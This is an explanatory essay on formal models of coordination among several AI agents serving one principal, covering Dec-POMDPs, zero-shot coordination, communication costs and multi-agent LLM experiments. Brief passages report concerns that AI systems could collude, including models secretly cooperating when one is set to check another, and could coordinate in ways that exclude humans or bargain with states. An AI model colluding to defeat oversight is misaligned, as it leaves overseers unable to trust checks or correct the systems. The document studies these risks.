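# Formal models of coordination among AI systems that serve one person

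## What Critch and Krueger asked for

When a person or institution gives a job to several AI systems, the systems must divide the work and avoid undoing what the others have done. A formal model of this coordination describes mathematically what each system can observe and do, and what counts as success for the group, so that one can ask which behavior would be best. The person or institution whose objective the systems serve is called the principal.

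In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how, in early 2026, he had 16 copies of the company's model Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a machine can run. Each copy worked in its own isolated software environment and merged its changes into a shared repository. To claim a task, a copy wrote a text file naming it, and any copy that found the task taken had to pick another. Carlini gave the copies no other way to communicate and put none of them in charge.

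While the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, this worked well, because each agent could take a different failure. But compiling the Linux kernel was one enormous job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini got them moving again with a new test script that compiled most of the kernel's files, picked at random, with an established compiler and left the rest to the new one, so that different agents ran into different bugs. The team finished with a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000.

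The agents were copies of one model working toward one goal, so their aims did not conflict. They duplicated work because an agent working on the bug could not see that fifteen others were working on it too, whereas a single agent doing all the work would have known.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call AI systems in this condition "operationally separated". Andrew Critch was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger at the Montreal institute Mila. Their report covers 29 directions for technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. They count AI systems as several rather than one when the systems run on physically or virtually separate computing units, and each unit moves a lot of information among its own sensors, processors and actuators but relatively little to the other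 units. The definition is rough, and separation is a matter of degree. Carlini's agents meet the definition even though every container ran the same model.

Critch and Krueger resist treating the whole fleet as one big agent and asking whether that agent does what its principal wants. This would be simpler, but it hides the hard part, which is deciding how much autonomy each unit should have, given what the group needs, and which unit is responsible for what. They don't expect faster hardware to solve the problem either. Communication between processes also has physical limits, so they think large systems will almost certainly stay separated at some scale.

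### A utility theory for groups

Critch and Krueger make their request in Direction 13, "Rigorous coordination models", which starts from a theorem about a single agent that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Suppose the agent chooses among gambles whose outcomes have known probabilities, and its preferences meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C). Then one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Leonard Savage later extended the result to agents that have to supply the probabilities themselves, as beliefs. Critch and Krueger have in mind an agent that combines both results by maximizing an expected value given its beliefs about the state of the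 world.

Such a theory is attractive because it sets a standard. Researchers can work out what a coherent agent with given goals and beliefs would do, and prove results about such agents before anyone builds one. Critch and Krueger ask whether a similar theory is possible for a group of agents that serves a single goal. It would also use utilities and beliefs, but they think it would need at least two more ingredients.

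One ingredient is communications, the packets of information that agents exchange. Critch and Krueger think messages deserve special treatment, rather than being modeled as just another action, because their direct effect is usually meant to fall only on the internal processing of the agents that exchange them. The other ingredient is norms, which are constraints or objectives on the policies of individual agents that keep the group working, as opposed to maximizing what each member contributes alone. A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do after each history of its own observations and actions. Critch and Krueger compare norms to human life, where we expect people to follow laws and customs rather than pursue even the greater good at all costs, and groups generally do better as a result.

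Carlini's text files involve both communication (writing the file) and a norm ("leave a claimed task alone"). The kernel episode also suggests how a theory would be useful. The rule worked when the job came in many small pieces but was useless when it came in one large piece. Carlini found this out by running it, but a good theory would have let someone predict it.

### A language for the problem

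The closest existing framework is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Daniel Bernstein and colleagues introduced in 2002. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) defines it through a short list of components and illustrates it with a standard toy problem, Dec-Tiger. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger.

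| Component | What it specifies | In Dec-Tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Who makes decisions | Two |
| States | The situations the world can be in | Tiger on the left, or tiger on the right |
| Starting distribution | How likely each state is at the outset | One half each |
| Actions | What each agent can do at each step | Open the left door, open the right door, or listen |
| Transition probabilities | How the next state depends on the current state and on all the agents' actions | If both listen, the tiger stays put; if anyone opens a door, the problem resets at random |
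| Observations | What each agent can perceive | A growl from the left or from the right |
| Observation probabilities | How likely each combination of observations is | If both listen, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85; otherwise the sound means nothing |
| Reward | One number for the whole team, given the state and the joint action | From +20 to −101 |
| Horizon | How many steps the problem lasts | The modeler's choice |

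The rewards favor acting together. If both agents open the treasure door, the team gets 20. If both open the tiger's door, it loses 50, and if they open different doors, it loses 100. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team gets 9 for the treasure and loses 101 for the tiger. If both listen, it loses 2. A solution is a joint policy, one policy for each agent, that maximizes the expected total reward. While acting, an agent sees only its own observations, not the other agent's actions or the reward.

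Suppose the agents have two steps and both listen first. If they could pool what they heard, their best plan would be to open a door if the two growls agreed and listen again otherwise. The growls agree 74.5% of the time, and when they agree they are right about 97% of the time, so the expected total would be about +10.8. Without pooling, each agent knows only its own growl. If each opens the door its own growl favors, they open different doors about a quarter of the time, and the expected total falls to about −14.2. The best plan for separated agents is to listen twice and never open a door, for a total of −4. The agents' goal and hearing are the same in all these cases, so the gap of nearly 15 points between the two best plans comes entirely from neither agent knowing what the other heard.

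Critch and Krueger recommend the Dec-POMDP as a language for making claims about coordination. Someone who wants to defend a coordination protocol can state a conjecture about Dec-POMDPs and try to prove it, or test the protocol against existing machine learning methods. They also review learning methods for cooperating agents, some of which train all the agents centrally and some of which let each agent learn by itself, and find that no architecture works well everywhere. None of the methods comes with a rigorous account of how coordination ought to work to be even sufficiently effective. Critch and Krueger want a theory that would help sort these methods, which the Dec-POMDP alone does not provide.

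Compared with the four ingredients, the definition looks incomplete. The reward stands in for utilities, and agents can form beliefs from the probabilities. But communication "has no special semantics", as Oliehoek and Amato put it. Two agents can communicate only if, for example, one can mark a blackboard and the other can observe the mark. The definition also has no separate component for norms. It specifies the best joint policy, but not what rule an agent should follow when nobody can compute that policy, which is usually the case outside small problems. Finally, a Dec-POMDP takes the reward as given, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from an agent's preferences.

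The question is much older than the AI literature on it. Oliehoek and Amato trace their framework back to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, whose theory of teams deals with decision-makers who have common interests but control different decisions and act on different information. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) presented the team as a particularly simple form of organization and a first step toward the scientific study of organizations in general. He listed von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games and Claude Shannon's theory of communication among the work that had prompted attempts at such a study, so two of the strands that ARCHES proposes to join already appeared together in 1955. The early models covered a single round of decisions. Later work added change over time and led to the Dec-POMDP.

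### Too little coordination, and too much

Critch and Krueger want theorems because they worry about two safety risks. Many machines that serve one person could coordinate badly and cause unintended damage, such as pollution or runaway energy consumption. Critch and Krueger also imagine systems that cooperate unexpectedly well and become capable of collective bargaining with states or powerful corporations, although nobody who deployed any one of them foresaw it. Proving that a group of AI systems will or will not become dangerous in either way requires exact definitions of its parts and of the rules by which they interact.

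Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures more finely. Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same objective to achieve it. Two agents have the same objective in this sense if they are on a team that wins or loses together, but not if each wants to win a prize that only one can have. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different objectives, when another outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation that we did not want.

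Miscoordination is the natural risk when several agents serve one principal. Hammond and colleagues consider this arrangement perhaps the most likely way for agents to have a truly common objective in practice. They illustrate the risk with simulations in which two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time, had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One copy was trained on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The results show that two agents can fail together even when each is competent by its own rules, but they are weak evidence of how often such clashes occur, because the experimenters built the clash in.

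Conflict should not arise among systems that really do share one principal's objective, but it can if training has left them with different objectives. The textbook cases of collusion involve rival firms fixing prices, but Hammond and colleagues extend the term to agents that have compatible interests and are jointly misaligned. They point out that many proposals for safe AI depend on AI systems *not* cooperating. A principal who has one model check another's work is relying on the two models not to cooperate.

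Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, while greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. If so, a theory that only helped AI systems work together would address the part of the problem most likely to fade without it. Miscoordination may not fade soon, though, since the agents in the compiler project were highly capable and still spent their effort overwriting one another's work.

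In its discussion of Direction 13, ARCHES warns that research on coordination lowers the risk of catastrophe only if people apply it in ways that avoid "runaway coordination schemes between AI systems". Critch and Krueger suggest that protocols in which a human could be one of the coordinating agents may be considerably safer in the long run than protocols that shut humans out. They don't argue for this in detail, but one plausible reason is that people can take part only in protocols whose pace and messages they can follow. They did not think the methods of 2020 were well suited to including people.

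Five months later, Critch was even less enthusiastic about the neighboring field of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents together using rewards. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scored ten existing fields by what Critch acknowledged was subjective judgment. It gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, compared with 8 each for interpretability and accountability. Critch expected the field's main use to be helping companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines that might endanger society. Cooperative AI, the study of how to build systems that cooperate, got no score of its own, but Critch thought the most promising multi-agent learning projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this might prevent destructive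 conflicts between fleets. Even that work could make it easier for machines to cooperate in ways that exclude humans, who might gradually lose their say. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored higher on educational value, with 6 out of 10, because it lets researchers see directly how hard it is to get a multi-agent system to behave well.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, commented under Critch's post that he would have ranked the fields differently, though he had not yet thought about it deeply. Critch also labeled each field by the simplest arrangement of humans and AI systems to which it applies. He put multi-agent reinforcement learning under several AI systems and no humans. The scheme has a category for one human with several AI systems, but none of the ten fields is in it.

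## What a shared objective does and does not secure

Carlini's agents all had the same goal, and they still overwrote one another's work. A shared goal guarantees less than one might hope, and game theorists can state exactly what it does guarantee.

In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. A Dec-POMDP becomes such a game if we count each agent's whole policy as a single move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The best joint policy in a common-payoff game is always a Nash equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by deviating, the whole team's payoff would rise, and the original joint policy would not have been the best. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld, Critch and colleagues, 2022) credits this point to Marschak and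 Radner and calls it obvious. It still matters because it rules out the usual worry when goals conflict, that a member will abandon the best plan for private gain.

Bad plans can be Nash equilibria too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline. Alice stands above and can see which it is, but she can only jump or stay put. Bob sees whether she jumps and then decides whether to pull. Since Alice would only jump if there were a trampoline, Bob can infer from her jump that pulling is safe. But if Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls, neither can do better by changing alone. Two popular learning algorithms usually get stuck on this plan, whereas several language models found the better one just by reasoning about the rules.

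A shared goal leads to good joint action only if someone finds a good joint policy, the agents can carry it out, and agents prepared by different people settle on the same policy.

### Finding the best joint policy

In Dec-Tiger, the two-door problem, a policy must cover every sequence of growls the agent might have heard. With two steps, each agent chooses one of three actions at the start and again for each of the two possible growls, so it has 27 possible policies and the pair has 729. With three steps the pair has about 4.8 million, with four about 200 trillion, and with five about 4 × 10²⁹.

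An algorithm need not check every joint policy, but there is a proven limit to how efficient it can be. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove that deciding whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least a given reward within a given number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A problem is NEXP-complete if it belongs to this class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

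Therefore, no algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. The worst case probably takes doubly exponential time. A single agent's problem can be solved in polynomial time if the agent sees the full state of the world, but the known exact algorithms take exponential time if it has only partial observations.

The proof also shows that the extra difficulty comes from separating the agents. It starts with the problem of deciding whether a huge grid can be filled with given types of tile, under rules about which types may sit next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this problem into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the answers could not belong to the same legal tiling, for instance because the squares are neighbors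 and the tiles may not touch. To be sure of never losing a point, the agents need policies that encode a legal tiling of the entire grid. A single agent that saw both squares would have the same goal, but would only have to name two tiles that fit together.

This is a worst-case result, and many problems are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard, if the agents do not affect each other's part of the world or each other's observations, and if together they see everything. Agents that edit the same code do not meet these conditions. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) covers a case closer to a fleet of copies, where the agents fall into a fixed number of groups and those within each group are interchangeable. The computation required then grows only polynomially with the number of agents, as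 long as everything else, including the number of steps, stays fixed.

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) notes that finding approximate solutions is, in the worst case, just as hard as finding exact ones. Practical methods therefore don't guarantee a solution that is optimal or close to it. The solver in *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) handles problems with millions of states by assuming that actions have predictable results. It computes each agent's best response to the others until the policies settle into a Nash equilibrium, which could be like the one in which Alice never jumps.

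### When the agents are copies

Even if someone finds the best joint policy, identical agents may be unable to carry it out. Emmons and colleagues imagine two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both make the same trip. If each taxi independently goes to work with probability *p*, they split up with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the expected payoff is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is one half, where it equals 1.5. The best joint policy sends the taxis on different trips and gives 2, but two copies with the same instructions and the same information can act differently only by chance.

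Policies are symmetric when agents in interchangeable positions have the same policy. Agents with symmetric policies can still behave differently, because they can respond to what they observe. If each taxi could read a number painted on its own door, both could follow the instruction "number one goes home, number two goes to work" and earn 2. A message or an assigned role could also distinguish them. The problem arises when the agents observe nothing that distinguishes them.

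Emmons and colleagues prove that such teams have at least one kind of stability. A shared policy is a local optimum if no small change, made by all the copies alike, would improve the team's result. Every such policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no single agent can improve the result by changing its own policy, even by a large amount.

To see why, suppose one agent could gain by switching to some action. Now let every copy shift a tiny probability δ toward that action. The chance that exactly one copy acts differently as a result is roughly proportional to δ, while the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to δ², which is far smaller. When only one copy changes, the team gains on average, by assumption. For a small enough δ, this gain outweighs any loss from two or more copies changing together, so the shared policy was not a local optimum.

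Developers often train one policy for all the agents in a team. If training reaches a local optimum, retraining just one agent cannot improve the team's payoff, so developers have to change at least two. In the taxi game, as long as one taxi tosses a coin, the expected payoff is 1.5 whatever the other does.

The guarantee does not hold when several agents change their policies together. Suppose one taxi chooses work with probability 0.5 + *d*, for some small *d*, and the other chooses home with the same probability. The expected payoff rises to 1.5 + 2*d*². If both lean toward work, it falls to 1.5 − 2*d*². Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, if any agent randomizes at a symmetric local optimum, some small joint change will raise the payoff. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, two to five players and two to five actions, the best symmetric policy they found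 involved randomizing in 36% to 60% of cases. In games that reward everyone for choosing the same action, it never did. Real tasks don't have random payoffs, so these figures show only that the problem isn't confined to contrived games.

Copies sometimes do best by giving up on the best joint policy. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. If all choose *a*, the team gets 1. If exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, it gets slightly more than 1. Otherwise it gets 0. Copies that try for the larger reward do best if each chooses *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, but even then exactly one robot chooses *b* only about 39% of the time. Always choosing *a* is much better, and because it involves no randomizing, it is also stable against small joint changes. The larger reward would have to exceed about 2.6 to be worth trying for.

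Experiments with language models show the same gap between choosing matching actions and choosing different ones. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had copies of thirteen models play one-round games without communication, telling each copy only that the others ran the same model. Most models did fairly well when both players had to choose the same action, but several of the small open models scored close to the worst possible result when the players had to choose different ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did well at both. Copies with nothing to tell them apart could not do much better than tossing coins when they had to choose different actions, so something must have distinguished the Luna copies. The experiment set them up as Player 1 and Player 2, and perhaps Luna used that.

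Role labels do not always help copies of a model coordinate. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model eight balls to collect, where a ball counted only if exactly one copy picked it. With the model's randomness turned off, the pair never finished, even when one copy was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". The labels did not specify who should take which ball, so both copies went for the same one and then corrected the collision in the same way. Turning up the randomness separated them some of the time, but it made them do worse in another version of the task, where both had to pick the same ball.

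### When different people prepare the agents

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) shows that exact copies will play the best symmetric policy if they treat their own choices as evidence about one another's. It notes that this would require the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. These requirements make exact copies less common than they may seem, and agents hired from several companies would not meet them.

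*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without talking. If they pull the same lever, they get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a payoff of 1 and the tenth has a payoff of 0.9. If the strangers have no shared labels for the levers, the nine better ones all look alike. Choosing among those nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. If both pull the tenth lever, they get 0.9.

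Self-play, the usual way to train an agent, pairs the agent with a copy of itself. An agent trained this way might learn to pull the fourth lever and earn 1 every time, while another developer's agent might learn to pull the seventh. Each has learned a convention, an arbitrary choice among equally good joint policies that works only if everyone makes the same choice. Both agents score perfectly in training but fail to coordinate when paired with each other.

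Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a partner one has never trained with. Hu and colleagues' solution, other-play, also trains an agent with itself, but it randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable under the rules of the game, so one player's fourth lever may be the other's seventh. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest average payoff over all these relabelings. Two players who follow a policy of choosing a lever that pays 1 now match only one time in nine. No other lever pays 0.9, so relabeling leaves that lever unchanged, and players who choose it always match. Other-play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never choose.

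Hu and colleagues argued that if developers can agree on a training method but not on labels, other-play is the best method to agree on. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a gap in this argument, which assumes that other-play has only one best policy. In their counterexample, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 point in a round if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's choice after the first round.

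In the first round they can only guess. If they match, both can repeat their choice or both can switch to the other lever, and either rule guarantees a match in the second round. If they miss, they guess again. Both rules have an expected total of 0.5, and other-play does not favor either one. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a miss in the second, and the expected total is −0.5. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents with other-play, some training runs produced one rule and some produced the other.

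Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-breaker. Each developer trains several policies, scores them with a function that does not depend on labels, and keeps the one with the highest score. The scoring function can be a neural network with random weights, as long as everyone uses the same weights. They prove that this version is optimal for the problem as they formalized it, but argue that it defeats the purpose of zero-shot coordination, which is to coordinate without conventions agreed in advance, because agreeing on an arbitrary scoring function is itself a convention. They suggest letting developers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, and admit that this distinction is vague.

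A shared tie-breaker may still be useful for agents that serve one principal. Treutlein and colleagues accept that it could work where a central authority can recommend it to every agent, and a principal is often in that position. It fails when the principal cannot change how the agents are trained or does not know which other agents they will meet.

Language models have an advantage over the players in these games because they can read descriptions in words. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems. Words can make an option stand out. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, programs written independently by different models almost always made the same pairings, A with 1 and C with 2, and therefore earned more than methods that ignore labels.

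In other games, the models disagreed about which choice was natural. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, with no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. Removing the wall lets Bob see the animal, so it guarantees a total of 5. The light would earn the full 10 if they had agreed on what it meant, but they haven't. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that there was no reason to prefer one meaning and then decided that "on" usually means cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog. Pairs of different models generally scored well below 5.

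Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. In the remaining cases with it, GPT-5.2 turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. These models are about a year old, but newer ones are not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

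Hayler and colleagues got better results by giving all the agents the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. With this instruction, two copies of GPT-5.2 removed the wall every time, as did two copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. But in a ten-round version of the game, which gave the agents time to establish a convention, the same instruction lowered the average score from 96 to 50 for Grok and from 83 to 50 for GPT-5.2. The agents kept giving up points for certainty when they could have learned to understand each other.

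### When agents choose their own work

These games are deliberately small. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested something closer to Carlini's project. They gave teams of one to five copies of a model twenty small programming subtasks, each a single function in its own file. They used three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) and three kinds of project, and varied how many subtasks had to wait for other subtasks to be finished. A program assigned the subtasks in advance in one experiment, while in the other the agents claimed subtasks themselves. They could message one another, and at the start of each round they all saw a list of who had claimed what.

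| Median result | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents chose their own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical team that chose its own work was slower than a single agent. Its members tried to write to the same file at the same time, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, and started on functions before the ones they depended on existed. They also sent more messages and made no progress in more rounds. In one run, three copies of Gemini all claimed the first subtask, a function for formatting numbers, in the first round. One copy planned to round to three decimal places and another to two. The list of claims could not prevent the duplication, because all three copies read it before any of them had claimed anything.

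The comparison probably makes the teams that chose for themselves look better than they were. Only these teams ever hit the limit on rounds, and Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated the runs that hit it and left out those that kept failing. These teams did have one real advantage, because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one had not started, so the team spent less time waiting.

Assigning the work in advance also requires knowing how it divides into tasks. Mieczkowski and colleagues had specified all twenty functions and the dependencies among them before the agents began. Nobody had such a list of the bugs that kept Carlini's compiler from producing a working Linux kernel.

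## What communication can restore, and what it costs

Carlini's agents might have managed without such a list if each had always known what the others had seen and done. If each agent in a Dec-POMDP broadcasts its latest observation after every step, and the broadcast is free, instant and complete, all the agents have the same information and can follow one joint policy as a single agent would. Roth (2007), in *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, credits Pynadath and Tambe with the formal proof that free communication turns the team's problem into a single agent's. The problem's complexity drops from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, where PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. In this ideal case, more communication never hurts, because a perfect reasoner can ignore whatever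 it doesn't need.

### Messages with a price

Real messages use bandwidth and take effort to compose, and a competitor may overhear them. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* therefore introduces the Dec-POMDP-Com, which adds a set of possible messages and a cost for sending them. After acting, each agent can broadcast a message, which the others receive as an extra observation, so a policy covers what to send as well as what to do.

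Dec-Tiger shows how a penalty for messages changes the best plan. Suppose there are two steps, both agents listen first, and each message subtracts 8 points. If one agent reports its growl, both can open the door that growl favors. They find the treasure 85% of the time, for an expected total of 7.5 before the penalty and −0.5 after it, which beats the −4 they get without messages. If both report, the expected total is 10.8 before the 16-point penalty and −5.2 after it. They can also reduce the penalty by agreeing that one agent will send a message only if its growl comes from the left. Silence then means the growl came from the right, the agent sends a message only half the time, and the expected total after the penalty is 3.5.

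Penalizing messages also brings back the original difficulty. If the penalty is so high that no agent ever sends one, the agents face an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so the problem with penalties cannot be easier in the worst case. Roth's compromise is to plan as if messages carried no penalty and decide during execution which ones are worth sending. In Dec-Tiger, Roth's agents sent 82% fewer messages than a team that always communicated, and earned 74% as much reward. They earned less because they acted more cautiously when they had not shared their observations.

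The Dec-POMDP-Com assumes that an agent can always send a message if it accepts a penalty. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, whether agents can communicate may depend on the state of the world and on what the agents do. Agents in contact share their histories on a common blackboard and follow a joint policy based on it, while an agent out of contact follows its own policy. The model includes the ordinary Dec-POMDP (never in contact) and the fully centralized problem (always in contact) as special cases. It is still NEXP-complete, and Al-Husseini and colleagues prove it equivalent to the Dec-POMDP-Com and to a model in which messages arrive after a fixed delay.

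They computed the best possible expected reward for several small problems:

| Problem | No communication | Communication in some situations | Full communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 8 steps | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 |
| Two agents fighting house fires, 5 steps | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Two agents pushing boxes, 4 steps | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Aircraft and ship evacuating a patient, 7 steps | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

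How much communication helps depends heavily on the task. In the evacuation, the aircraft and ship must pick up and deliver the patient together. They can communicate only in certain positions near the two sites, but that is enough to get 96% of the value of full communication. The firefighters can communicate when they work on the same house. This gains them nothing, but even full communication would hardly help them.

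These models give messages the special place in the theory that Critch and Krueger wanted. They don't make the theory more powerful, since one can rewrite a Dec-POMDP-Com as an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

### When a message may not arrive

Using silence to mean "right" works only if the channel never loses a message. If it loses one, the agents open different doors and the team loses 100 points. Asking for confirmation does not eliminate this risk, because the confirmation can also get lost.

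*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyzes this difficulty through the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on opposite hills will defeat the enemy in the valley if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture, and neither has a prior plan to attack.

No protocol can get the two generals to attack while guaranteeing that neither ever attacks alone. Suppose one could, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages after which both attack. The general who sent the last of these messages cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, the other must also attack even if the message is lost. So one fewer message would have been enough, which is a contradiction. The only exception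 is if the generals would attack without any messages, and they have no plan to do that.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each confirmation adds only one more level. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge, and that nothing new can become common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the result for channels with no upper limit on how long a message may take, so the problem isn't limited to lost messages.

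Common knowledge can come from a public announcement, even one that tells nobody a new fact. Halpern and Moses describe two children with muddy foreheads, each of whom can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can prove their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each now realizes that the other must have seen mud, so when he asks again, both say yes. If he had secretly told each child this instead, neither could have worked it out. By the same reasoning, a principal who gives every agent the same instruction should also tell them that all the others have it.

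The theorem rules out guaranteed coordination, but coordination can still be very likely. If a general sends three messengers and the enemy independently captures each with probability 10%, the chance that all three are captured is one in a thousand. An agent that maximizes expected reward, as in a Dec-POMDP, may find that risk worth taking. The risk matters more to someone who wants to prove that no system in a fleet will ever act without the others. Halpern and Moses also show that weaker kinds of agreement, such as acting within a fixed time of each other, are possible in many cases where common knowledge is not.

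### Whether to divide the work at all

Agents often do not have to act at the same time. One agent can read some material and write a summary, and another can continue from that summary. If a single agent could have read all the material, it is not obvious why the principal should divide the work.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that in principle a team has no advantage over a single agent with the full context. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much one variable reveals about another. The messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. An agent with the full context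 could write the same messages and then answer as the team would, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

The argument assumes that a single agent could have the whole context and would use it perfectly. The first assumption may fail when agents collect information in different places. The second fails if a long context makes the agent miss things, and Tran and Kiela point out that the inequality then no longer guarantees that the agent beats a team working from good summaries. The argument also ignores the time that a team can save by working in parallel.

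One study compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require combining several facts, giving the agent and each team the same total number of tokens for reasoning. The single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every token limit except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. Its lead was sometimes small; with 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions, while the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. The results are stronger evidence that these teams didn't help than that they did much harm.

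Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, built a simple model of what happens when the premise of perfect use fails. A task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. Each step has a loss, defined as the negative natural logarithm of its probability of success, so the losses add up and the task succeeds with probability *e* raised to minus their total. As a single agent works, its context grows, and so does its loss per step. A team gives each new agent a fresh context and a summary, but every handoff adds its own loss.

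In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. The loss on a step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. At step *t*, a single agent has 1,000 + 400*t* tokens in its context, so its loss on that step is 0.007 + 0.002*t*. Over ten steps the losses add up to 0.18, which gives an 84% chance of success.

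Now suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction. It receives a 300-token summary, and each handoff adds a loss of 0.02. The first agent loses 0.009. Each later agent has 1,700 tokens in its context and loses 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff. The total loss over ten steps is 0.2835, which gives a 75% chance of success. Over 50 steps, the single agent's total loss is 2.90 and the team's is about 1.50.

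| Transactions | One agent | New agent after every transaction | New agent after every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |

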